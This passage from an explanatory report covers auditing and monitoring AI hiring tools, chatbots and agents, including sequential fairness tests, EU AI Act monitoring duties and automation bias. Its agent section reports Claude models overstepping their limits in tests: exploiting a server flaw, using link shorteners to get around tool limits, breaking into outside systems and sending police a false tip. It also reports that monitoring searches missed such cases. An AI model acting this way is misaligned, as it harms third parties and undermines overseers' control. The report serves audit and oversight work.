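| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
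| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The gaps in the two higher salary bands and in full-time work were significant. Women were also matched to vacancies with a minimum salary €1,147 lower on average, and this gap remained within 15 of 20 sectors.

Galdón-Clavell, whose firm Eticas sells audits, concludes that an audit of overall results would have found the system fair. Her data support this only for hiring, because the overall figure describes hiring while the breakdowns describe shortlisting. Across all jobs combined, women were less likely than men to be shortlisted, by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 in 2022, so a single ratio for shortlisting might have revealed part of the problem. The hiring figure is also less reliable than the shortlisting figures because the agency doesn't systematically collect employers' final decisions.

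The cause is harder to establish. Gender was missing from 24% of the records, and the data contained nothing on candidates' skills or experience. The agency kept no record of the analysts' search terms, and TalentClue did not disclose how its ranking worked. The gaps could come from the candidates' qualifications, the software, the analysts, or a combination.

The audit also found no one aged 55 or over in the data at any stage, although this age group made up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. They may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data. A group with no applicants has no selection rate from which to calculate an impact ratio, so Galdón-Clavell could detect the gap only by comparing the candidates with the city's labour force.

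## Monitoring a system between audits

An audit covers a period that has already ended. If the supermarket chain's tool begins in July to treat Black applicants for finance jobs worse, an audit each January will reveal it six months later at the earliest. Monitoring shortens that delay, but it requires a different kind of statistical test than annual audits do.

### What an annual audit misses

A yearly average can hide a large gap that lasted for months. Suppose a tool selects 45% of white applicants throughout the year, but selects 45% of Black applicants from January to June and 30% from July to December. If equal numbers apply each month, the yearly rate for Black applicants is 37.5% and their impact ratio is 0.83, which satisfies the four-fifths rule even though the ratio from July onwards is 0.67.

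Drift is one possible cause. The inputs can drift, for example when the chain opens stores in a region where applicants have different qualifications. The link between inputs and outcomes can also drift. Once the warehouse buys lifting machines, for example, experience of heavy lifting no longer predicts who will do well, but the tool still favors applicants who have it. Staff can detect a change in the inputs by comparing this month's applications with last year's. To detect a change in the link, they have to track how the people they hired perform.

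People also adapt to a system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists this among the reasons tests before release can't predict how a system will behave in use. Once applicants learn that a filter rewards certain phrases, they copy them, and the phrases stop distinguishing good applicants from bad ones.

Software updates can suddenly change a system's results, and the vendor may not control every update. Many hiring tools now rely on a general-purpose language model made by another company. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, studied this arrangement with developers and compliance staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They found that a vendor may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show that its product complies with the AI Act. If the model's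 maker changes the model, the vendor may notice only that applicants' scores have changed.

The employer can also cause the change. It might take a tool that was audited on warehouse applicants and start using it to choose school-leavers for apprenticeships. A manager might raise the cut-off score during a busy month, which in the earlier example reduced women's impact ratio from 0.96 to 0.6. The software stays the same in both cases, so the vendor has no reason to look for a problem.

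### Setting up the monitoring

Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating an audit as an ongoing estimate of the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit, such as a maximum gap between groups. Their paper sets out a research agenda, not a tested procedure. For an employer like the supermarket chain, a workable design has five steps.

1. **Log every decision.** Each entry needs the date, the job, the version of every component, the cut-off in force, the fields the tool extracted from the résumé, the score, the recommendation and the final human decision. Applicants' race and sex belong in a separate file, linked by a code. Without version numbers, staff might see that a ratio fell in July but not connect it with an update that month.
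2. **Choose the groups and measures in advance.** The chain should track selection rates and impact ratios separately for each job, because pooling the jobs hid the gap in finance. It should add some measures that need no data on race or sex, such as the share of résumés with a blank degree field, the average score, and how often recruiters overrule the tool.
3. **Match the frequency to the number of applicants.** Staff can check for blank fields daily, but a weekly impact ratio means little for a group with five applicants a week. Before installing an update, they can run the old and new versions on the same 500 applications and compare who passes.
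4. **Name the person who reads the alerts.** That person should not be under pressure to fill vacancies, since a recruiter with 20 empty posts has a reason to dismiss a warning. They should record each alert and how they explained it.
5. **Add complaints and incident reports to the same record.** Staff should note the job, date and software version for each one, so that they can see whether several complaints followed the same change.

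The measures in the second step that need no group data often give the earliest warning. In the earlier example, the résumé parser missed the degrees of 4% of group A and 30% of group B. If the two groups send equal numbers of applications, the parser misses the degree on 17% of all résumés that list one. An employer that knows the usual figure is 4% would notice this within days, before it had enough applicants to measure a gap between groups.

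Complaints can reveal failures that no measure covers. For example, an online assessment might time out for people who use screen-reading software. If the employer has no data on disability, its impact ratios would not show the problem, but a complaint from one applicant could. However, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a tool is working, because rejected applicants rarely know what the software did.

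Bias is only part of what an organisation might watch. Vadlamani and colleagues adopt six subjects from a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST):

- whether the system still performs as intended;
- whether the surrounding infrastructure works;
- how people use its output;
- safety and security;
- compliance with laws and policies;
- wider effects on society.

If recruiters stop reading applications and simply accept a hiring tool's ranking, the tool's own figures may not change, but its ranking now determines who gets the job.

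### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Selection rates are available at once, but the chain won't know for months whether the people it selected were good choices. Comparing recent hires with earlier ones can mislead. Suppose 20% of new hires leave within a year, half of them in the first three months. In January, the chain finds that only 10% of the people it hired in October have left, compared with 20% of those it hired the previous January. The October figure is lower only because that group has had less time to leave. The chain should compare each group of hires at the same point, such as three months after they started.

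The chain never learns how rejected applicants would have performed, and this can hide a serious failure. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 50 of whom could do the job. The tool selects 50 people from A, including 40 who can do the job, and 20 from B, including 16 who can. In both groups, 80% of those hired succeed, so a manager who tracks only performance sees no difference. But the tool selected 80% of the qualified people in A and only 32% of those in B. If the vendor then retrains the tool on the records of people hired, the problem can persist, because those records include none of the qualified people the tool rejected.

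The impact ratio of 0.4 would measure the gap in selection but not explain it, and the employer might assume that B had fewer qualified applicants. The employer can check by interviewing a random sample of the people the tool rejected, without telling the interviewers who was rejected. If it interviews 50 of 1,000 rejected applicants and finds 10 suitable, the best estimate is that the tool rejected 200 suitable people, with a range of about 90 to 310. An interview is only a rough guide to how someone would perform, but this estimate is still much better than no information. This approach is harder to justify in lending, where the lender would have to make loans it expected to lose money on.

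### Why repeated tests give false alarms

Repeating the annual audit's z-test every month is an obvious way to monitor a tool, but it is likely to produce false alarms over time. Even if the tool treats both groups equally, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, with monthly tests and 93% with weekly tests.

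Testing all the data collected so far, instead of each month's separately, makes false alarms less likely because the tests overlap. But twelve tests on a growing data set still produce a false alarm about 20% of the time, and the chance keeps rising as the chain keeps testing. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction doesn't fit this situation well either, because it ranks a complete set of results, and a monitoring team doesn't know how many tests it will eventually run.

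Alternatively, the team can make each test stricter than the last. If it allows a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in the first month, 1.25% in the second, and half as much again each month, the total chance of a false alarm never exceeds 5%. But by the tenth month, the test will flag a gap only if chance would produce one that large less than about once in 20,000 times. If a tool becomes biased late in the year, the bias could go undetected for a long time.

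### Testing by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that lets staff check the results after every applicant. In the test, an imaginary sceptic bets that the system is unfair. If the sceptic's wealth grows large, that is evidence of unfairness.

The sceptic starts with a wealth of 1. The test takes applicants in pairs, one from each group, and after each pair multiplies the wealth by:

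1 + λ(*a* − *b*)

Here *a* is 1 if the tool selected the applicant from group A and 0 if it didn't, and *b* is the same for group B. The stake, λ, is the share of the wealth that the sceptic bets on A's applicant doing better. The sceptic must choose it before seeing the pair's results.

In the chain's finance jobs, the tool selects 45% of white applicants (group A) and 30% of Black applicants (group B). With a stake of 0.3, each pair has one of three effects:

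| Result | Wealth multiplied by | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the white applicant selected | 1.3 | 31.5% |
| Only the Black applicant selected | 0.7 | 16.5% |
| Both selected, or neither | 1 | 52% |

An alarm sounds when the sceptic's wealth reaches 20. If the tool selects both groups at the same rate, gains and losses are equally likely, so the sceptic's wealth stays at 1 on average. It can therefore reach 20 in at most one in 20 such games. If it did so in more, and each sceptic stopped betting at 20, their wealth alone would bring the average above 1. The chance of a false alarm is thus at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. Setting the alarm at 100 would lower that limit to 1%.

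To estimate how long a real gap takes to trigger the alarm, staff can use logarithms, which turn repeated multiplication into addition:

1. The average growth per pair is 0.315 × ln 1.3 + 0.165 × ln 0.7, or about 0.0238.
2. To reach 20, the wealth has to grow by ln 20, or about 3.00.
3. Dividing 3.00 by 0.0238 gives roughly 126 pairs.

The actual number varies by chance. The chain receives about 19 finance applications a week from each group, so the alarm would typically sound after six or seven weeks. If only 60% of applicants state their race, the alarm would take about eleven weeks.

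A fixed stake works badly when the gap differs from the one the sceptic expected. If the rates were 45% and 40%, a stake of 0.3 would be too high, and the losses would usually outweigh the gains. Even with the best stake for that gap, about 0.1, the test would need roughly 1,170 pairs to raise the alarm. A gap one-third as large takes about nine times as long to find. Chugg and colleagues therefore adjust the stake after each pair, using the results so far. The stake starts at zero and stays between −0.5 and 0.5. It becomes negative if group B is doing better, so the test can detect a gap in either direction.

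Staff may not want an alarm for a gap of half a percentage point. Chugg and colleagues offer a version that ignores gaps below a chosen size by running two games, one for each direction, each with its alarm at 40. Detection takes longer with this version. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, detecting the finance gap would take about 345 pairs even with the best fixed stake. Monitoring many measures also requires a higher alarm level. For 20 measures, an alarm at 400 keeps the chance of any false alarm during the whole period to 5%, but doubles the typical wait.

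The test also works when a tool is fair at first and becomes biased later. Chugg and colleagues proved that, if the gap then persists, their method usually finds it about as quickly as a gap that existed from the start. They offer no guarantee for a gap that appears and then closes. If staff check some kinds of applicant more often than others, the method can weight the results to compensate, provided staff know how likely each person was to be sampled.

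Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with ordinary tests on data about credit defaults, incomes and health insurance. Repeating an ordinary test without correction was occasionally faster, but in those cases it raised a false alarm more than half the time. Halving the permitted error at each test was usually slower than the betting test. When they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, the betting test again gave the best balance between speed and false alarms.

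These results strongly support using a sequential test instead of a monthly z-test. But missing answers about race can still hide a real gap, and staff still need the impact ratio to see how large a gap is.

### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act, which will bind hardly any provider before December 2027, requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up "post-market monitoring". The wording compiled by Osborne Clarke contains these main duties:

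- The provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime.
- The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.
- Where relevant, the provider must analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.
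- The provider must base the monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation.

Monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Police and other law enforcement deployers do not have to hand over sensitive operational data. Makers of products that already need a monitoring plan under other EU laws, such as medical devices, can add the AI Act's elements to that plan if the protection is equivalent. Banks and insurers have a similar option for systems such as credit scoring.

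*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) contrasts the EU's monitoring duties with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which also covers continuing monitoring but is voluntary. The paper cites legal commentators who consider the EU's duties the sharpest of their kind in any law written specifically for AI.

Monitoring for bias may be hard to carry out. A hiring vendor doesn't usually know the ethnic origin of its customers' applicants, so it depends on employers for that information. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems and inform the provider where relevant. Since Article 4a bars employers from passing on the ethnic data they collect under it, they would have to send the vendor only the totals for each group, which the vendor could then compare across its customers.

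Article 72 also doesn't specify which measures to use, which groups to compare or how often to compare them. The original Act required the European Commission to fill some of these gaps by 2 February 2026, with a binding template and a list of what every plan must contain. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) observes that, until then, providers had little guidance beyond the monitoring system's scope and general recommendations. The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to set a binding template and instead requires it to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for hiring systems begin. According to the preamble, this template is voluntary.

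The European Union explains in the preamble that it wants uniform rules only where they are strictly necessary and wants providers to be able to fit the monitoring to their own organisation. A presentation on the Omnibus in a Council of the EU working document likewise lists a need for "flexibility in post-market monitoring". This reasoning has some merit. A lift maker has to watch for mechanical danger, while a hiring vendor has to compare groups of people, so a single form could produce many answers that are useless to both. Providers are also still legally required to monitor their systems and to have a written plan.

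*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint statement by the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, argues that the Omnibus as a whole increases reliance on future guidance and weakens accountability. That criticism fits Article 72 well. A vendor could write a plan that tracks only overall accuracy, and a regulator would have no mandatory list to show that comparisons between groups were missing. Vendors' plans will also be harder to compare.

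The critics are more persuasive about the list than about the template. The EU could have let providers choose their own format while requiring every plan to state the groups, the measures, the frequency and the person responsible. The voluntary template may achieve much of this if regulators treat it as the norm and ask providers to explain any omissions. Providers will have only three months to adapt to it, so careful providers will need to design their monitoring before the guidance appears.

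### Evidence from medicine

Hospitals have more experience with monitoring than employers do. They also have better data, because medical records often show what happened to patients whether or not a model flagged them.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how drift led the University of Michigan's hospital to switch off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in April 2020. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the alert had begun to give false warnings.

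A model's performance gap between groups can also change over time, even if the model is kept up to date, as Davis and colleagues (2025) found in *Emerging algorithmic bias*. Using records of about 1.7 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, they trained models on 2013 data to predict which patients would die, develop pneumonia or return to hospital within 30 days of surgery. They then measured the models' performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

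Updating a model changed its overall performance more than it changed these gaps. When fairness had drifted, an update sometimes restored it and sometimes made the gap worse. An organisation that retrains a model to recover its accuracy should therefore compare the groups again. The study used past records, so it does not show how doctors would have responded to the models' predictions.

Acting on a model's warnings can make the model look less accurate. If a model warns that a patient will develop sepsis, and doctors prevent it with early treatment, the records make the warning look like a false alarm. A hospital that judges the model only by whether patients developed sepsis may conclude that it is getting worse when its warnings are helping. Staff need to record what treatment followed each alert, just as an employer needs to record when recruiters overrule a tool.

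The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has addressed monitoring mainly through guidance to manufacturers. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance recommending that makers of AI devices plan how to monitor performance after sale. Guidance it finalised in December 2024 covers updates. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise future changes in advance, with a plan that must describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

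This approach suits planned updates better than drift, which is unplanned. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how best to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including how to detect and respond to drift. Many hospital prediction models fall outside the FDA's device rules, so the hospital may be the only organisation able to check them.

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. The share that monitored continuously may have been lower, because a single evaluation was enough for a hospital to be counted. Hospitals with high operating margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to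 run these local checks, so patients at poorer hospitals were more likely to depend on models that nobody had tested on those hospitals' own patients.

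## Checking for compliance failures other than bias

An employer can break the law even if its hiring tool selects every group at the same rate. The supermarket chain, for example, might send its notices late, delete its logs, or let recruiters approve rejections without reading the applications. An auditor can find such failures by turning each legal duty into a question they can answer with records or an experiment.

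### From legal duty to test

Most compliance duties produce a document, and an auditor can quickly check that it exists. But the control (the procedure that carries out the duty) may still not work. For example, an appeals policy may direct applicants to a mailbox that nobody reads. To test the control, the auditor has to follow real cases through it or submit invented ones.

| Duty | Document an auditor might accept | Test of whether the control works |
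|---|---|---|
| Notice in time | A template for the notice | Compare the date each applicant got the notice with the date the tool first scored them |
| Opt-out or appeal | A link on the careers page | Send requests from invented applicants and see who answers, when, and with what authority |
| Logs | A retention policy | Choose old decisions and try to reconstruct them from the logs alone |
| Approved purpose | A contract listing permitted uses | Compare the jobs and departments in the logs with the list |
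| Human review | A procedure naming the reviewer | Measure override rates and time per case, and plant errors |
| True statements to customers | Text approved by the legal department | Ask the system questions with known answers, and compare advertising claims with test results |

The auditor must also draw the sample from the tool's log of the people it scored, and then look for each person's notice. A sample drawn from the file of notices sent would leave out anyone who was not sent one. New York City also lets employers post the notice on their websites. In that case the auditor needs to know when the page went up, because a notice that is there today may have been posted only recently. The city's regulator reviewed employers' websites and missed apparent breaches that state auditors later found.

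The best way to test an appeal procedure is to send it invented requests. Suppose the auditor sends the chain 20 requests for a human to reconsider a rejection. Of these, 18 get an automatic acknowledgement, 11 reach a person, and only 4 reach someone with the authority to change the result. The procedure works a fifth of the time, but an auditor who only checked for an appeal link would have passed the chain.

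Auditors should check whether someone can use the logs to explain an old decision. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. But if an auditor asks about an applicant rejected five months ago, and the log records the score but not the cut-off, the deployer can't show why it rejected the applicant even though it kept the log.

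The auditor can also find some unapproved uses in the logs, such as when a warehouse tool starts to score apprentices. If a recruiter pastes résumés into a separate chatbot, that won't appear in the logs, but the auditor can look for it by checking software expenses and network records and by asking recruiters to show how they handled their last few vacancies.

### How many files to check

A computer can compare two dates for all of the chain's 4,000 applicants, so auditors don't need to sample them. Sampling is for checks that require a person to read the evidence, such as whether a rejection letter gave the real reason.

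Finding no failures in a sample doesn't prove that there are none. If a share *p* of all files contain a failure, the chance that *n* randomly drawn files contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 files, *p* is 0.0099, or about 1%. For 30 files it is about 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of files gives nearly the same answers. The limit rises if the auditor finds even one failure:

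| Files checked | Highest plausible failure rate, none found | Highest plausible failure rate, one found |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

If an auditor checks a random sample of 300 of the chain's 4,000 applicants and finds no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that there are no more than about 40 failures among all 4,000. With a sample of only 30, that limit rises to about 380.

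The calculation holds only if the auditor draws the files at random. If a manager picks them, the manager may choose files already known to be clean, and the results may not reflect the rest. A random sample can also miss a failure confined to one place. If one store handles 20 of the 4,000 applications and never sends a notice, a random sample of 300 has about a one-in-five chance of including none of that store's files. The auditor should therefore also take a few files from every store.

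### Testing human review

Colorado and California both attach legal consequences to human review, and the EU will require human oversight of high-risk systems. A signature shows that someone approved a decision, but they may have done so without thinking about it.

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reverse, is the easiest measure to obtain. If a tool is wrong about 10% of applicants and reviewers reverse only 1% of its recommendations, they must be missing at least nine errors in ten. A rate of 10% would not prove that they were doing well, because they might be reversing correct recommendations. The employer also rarely knows how often the tool is wrong, and a very accurate tool needs few overrides. A low rate is therefore a reason to investigate further, not proof that reviewers are missing errors.

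The time a reviewer spends on each case can expose the worst reviewing. A recruiter who approves 240 rejections in an hour spends an average of 15 seconds on each, too little to read a résumé. Long times are less informative, since an application may stay open on the screen while the recruiter is at lunch.

Planting errors gives the clearest answer:

1. The auditor collects invented applications, or closed cases on which independent experts have agreed.
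2. The auditor attaches a wrong recommendation to some and a correct one to the rest. Without the correct ones, a reviewer who reversed everything would get a perfect score.
3. Reviewers receive these cases among their normal work, without knowing which they are.
4. The auditor counts the errors they catch and the correct recommendations they reverse, and removes the cases before they affect any real applicant.

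If reviewers catch 10 of 40 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 25%, with a range of about 13% to 41%. Alternatively, the auditor can give the same files to a second group of reviewers who don't see the tool's recommendations. If reviewers agree with the tool 97% of the time when they see its recommendations and 80% when they don't, the recommendations are changing many decisions.

Experiments of this kind have found strong deference, even among experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were right just under half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

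*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, tested how AI recommendations affect résumé screening. With no recommendations, or with neutral ones, the 528 online participants chose candidates of all racial groups at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, up to 90% of the time. Recruiters who will work with the person they choose may be more careful, but an employer that relies on this assumption should test it.

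### A standard that weak audits can pass

Crime laboratories have had a formal standard for testing one kind of software since 2020. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared that standard with the test reports laboratories wrote.

Probabilistic genotyping software interprets DNA samples that may contain material from several people. An analyst enters the crime-scene sample, a suspect's profile and an estimate of how many people contributed to it. The program then calculates how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed than if the suspect did not. The makers of STRmix, a leading program, say it has been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

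The standard, ASB 018, covers the tests a laboratory runs before using such software in real cases. According to its text and an accompanying factsheet, the tests should establish which kinds of sample the software gives reliable results for. This implies that the laboratory should not use the software on other kinds.

Jin and colleagues studied five reports on STRmix, totaling more than 280 pages. Two came from New York City's laboratory and the others from Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach. The researchers read each of the standard's requirements as permissively as its wording allowed and concluded that all five reports could pass. Three of the reports were older than the standard, so those laboratories could have complied without changing anything.

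| Aim of the standard | What the reports contained |
|---|---|
| Test the software together with the analyst's choices | Palm Beach and Maryland entered the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case has to estimate |
| Compare results with limits fixed in advance | Often no explicit limits; Maryland missed up to 16% of true contributors and described the performance as expected |
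| Test enough samples | No report discussed whether its samples were sufficient; Maryland tested consistency between runs on one four-person sample |
| Set boundaries on use | No report used the failures it found to rule out any kind of DNA sample |

The software's accuracy depends heavily on the analyst's estimate of the number of contributors. In New York's later report, analysts underestimated that number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software wrongly excluded some true contributors when the estimate was too low. The same report claimed that a "trained analyst" would notice and correct certain other errors, but the laboratory never tested whether analysts do. An employer makes the same mistake if it responds to every doubt about a hiring tool by saying that a recruiter makes the final decision.

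Jin and colleagues blame the wording of ASB 018, which directs laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate. A laboratory can do both with very little testing. The standard also refers to the software's "limitations" without defining them or requiring anyone to list them. Such gaps can affect trials. Federal courts have excluded results from samples outside the range a laboratory had tested, but a defendant can't request that exclusion if the laboratory never set a range. In another case, a federal court treated compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to admit the evidence.

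The study has limits. The researchers found only five reports in a voluntary repository, although they expect about a hundred exist, and an official assessor might read the requirements more strictly. Two of the five researchers often testify as experts in cases involving STRmix. Their analysis concerns the quality of the tests, so it does not show that the software gave a wrong result in any trial.

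Vague wording gives laboratories the freedom they need to handle different samples. Jin and colleagues reply that a standard can let each laboratory choose its own limits and still require it to write them down before testing. That is convincing, and it would work for AI audits too. An employer can meet a duty to "consider" human oversight by doing almost nothing. If the employer instead had to state what share of planted errors reviewers must catch, and then measure the share they do catch, it could still choose the figure, but the auditor would have something to check.

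### Chatbots

A résumé filter has only a few possible outputs, but a chatbot can produce any sentence, so an auditor can't list every way it might mislead a customer.

The best-known case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. It linked to a page on the airline's website with the correct rule, that the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Air Canada refused Moffatt's claim and argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, found that it had not taken reasonable care, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

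A correct written policy doesn't show that a chatbot states it correctly, so an auditor should test the chatbot's replies against the company's rules. The test starts with rules on matters that cost customers money, such as refunds, fees and deadlines. For each rule, the auditor writes questions with a known answer, phrases them in many ways, including as a confused or upset customer might, and compares the replies with the rule. The auditor should ask each question more than once, because the chatbot's answers may vary. Reading a random sample of real conversations adds questions that the auditor didn't think of.

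Even if an audit finds no failures in a sample of 300 conversations, the true failure rate could be 1%, or 10,000 wrong answers in a million conversations.

### Agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks itself, for example by visiting websites and filling in forms. Anthropic's report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which the company's Claude models, acting as agents, did things they should not have done. They ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a fee or access token, and used link shorteners to get around limits on a tool. The report covers Anthropic's own tests and internal use, not a legally required audit.

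In one case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description.

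Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but in Anthropic's words they "did not rule out form submissions". An auditor who compared Claude's actions with that list might have found no clear breach, because the list did not mention false statements to the police. Permitting only named actions on named sites is safer. An auditor can test this restriction by giving the agent a task that requires a forbidden action on a dummy site.

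Anthropic was slow to detect the failure described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Claude sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. The company took another nine days to tell the police, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic shut down the automated process and turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

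An agent's log has to support this kind of search. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) call for an auditable chain from the source data through the system's decision to the action and its effect. A log with only the agent's final message might show that the agent completed a task but not that the task was to make a false report of a crime.

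Small samples of such logs usually miss rare failures. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 runs, a random sample of 300 runs has a 3% chance of including a case, and an auditor would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance. Companies therefore search the logs by computer, but a search can also miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during security tests. The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, which contained a fourth case.

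Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The company reported on 9 September that it had found no other case as severe. It discovered the police tip 19 days later. The tip doesn't contradict that report, because Anthropic considers it far less serious than a break-in, but a search designed to find one kind of failure may miss another. An automated reviewer needs to be tested just as a human one does. The auditor can plant transcripts of known violations, including some of a kind the search was not designed for, and count how many it finds.

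## Setting the rules that turn a finding into action

The supermarket chain now knows that its tool selects 30% of Black applicants for finance jobs and 45% of white ones, an impact ratio of 0.67. A manager with posts to fill may prefer to keep waiting for another quarter's figures before acting. A trigger limits this delay by setting in advance what action each finding requires, who must take it and by when.

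### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has six parts. The table gives a rule that the chain might adopt for each.

| Part | What it settles | A rule for the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Which results require a response | For any single job, *z* is at least 1.96, and either the ratio is below 0.8 or the gap costs a group at least 100 selections a year |
| Severity | How quickly people must act | Urgent if the ratio is below 0.75, otherwise ordinary |
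| Responsible person | Who decides | The head of compliance or a named deputy |
| Deadline | When the decision is due | 10 working days if urgent, 30 if ordinary |
| Default action | What happens if nobody decides in time | The tool stops rejecting applicants for that job, and recruiters read every application |
| Notice | Who has to know | The vendor at once; affected applicants within 30 days of the decision |

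The finance gap meets this threshold and is urgent. The warehouse gap also meets it because the tool would have had to select 100 more white applicants to match the rate for Black applicants, even though white applicants' ratio there is 0.83. Checking the number of people affected as well as the ratio matters most in large pools. If a tool selects 40% of one group and 34% of another, the ratio is 0.85, but if the second group has 25,000 applicants, 1,500 more of them would have been selected at the first group's rate.

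The chain can set the deadline by estimating how many people a delay would affect. It gets about 19 finance applications a week from Black applicants, and the gap is 15 percentage points, so each week the tool turns away about three people it would have selected at the white applicants' rate. That adds up to about six people over two weeks and 74 over six months.

The default action matters because, without one, the tool keeps running after a missed deadline. The default also has to be practical, or managers will find a reason to suspend it. The chain receives about 38 finance applications a week, and at ten minutes each, a recruiter could read them all in a little over six hours. An employer with 4,000 applications a week would need a different default, such as going back to the last version that passed an audit. Switching a system off can also do harm, as when a hospital disables a sepsis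 alert and loses its correct warnings along with the false ones.

Notifying rejected applicants of the problem lets them ask for reconsideration. A company's lawyers may object that the notice will become evidence in a lawsuit. That legal risk is real, but it is also one of the few pressures that would make the company act. A reasonable compromise is to check the data before sending notices, so that a counting error doesn't alarm a thousand people.

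### Automatic rules or case-by-case judgement

An automatic trigger works quickly, treats every department alike and is hard for a senior manager to dispute, but it ignores context. If the tool selected 360 Black applicants for finance jobs, the ratio would be exactly 0.8. With 359 it would fall below the threshold, though the difference is practically meaningless. A human reviewer can allow for this, and can notice that a recruitment drive brought in unusual applicants or that someone loaded the wrong file, but can also explain away a genuine problem.

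A hard threshold also gives the company a reason to choose flattering data. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors chosen and paid by the plants reported pollution readings that clustered just below the legal limit. An employer can get a similar result without falsifying anything. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 50% and 38%, a ratio of 0.76, and each group submits 200 applications a quarter. In about a third of quarters, chance alone will lift the ratio to 0.8 or more. An employer that may pick its best quarter out of four will have about an 80% chance of passing, compared with about 19% if it must use the full year's figures. Pooling data across jobs is easier still, since the chain's two jobs together have a ratio of 0.95.

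The chain can remove most of this freedom by writing down the period, jobs, software versions and treatment of missing answers before anyone sees the results. It can also make the first consequence of crossing the threshold mild, because managers have more reason to manipulate a figure that could get their tool banned than one that would start an investigation.

An automatic rule should start the investigation and protect applicants while it runs, because the pressure to wait is strongest at the start. Finding the cause and choosing a permanent correction require judgement. Anyone who closes an alarm without acting should have to record why, and the next auditor should read a sample of those reasons.

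### What the laws require

Few laws contain all six parts. New York City's Local Law 144 specifies what to measure and publish but sets no passing score, deadline for correction or default action. The EU's AI Act provides for strong actions and short deadlines but sets no numerical threshold for triggering them.

#### The EU AI Act

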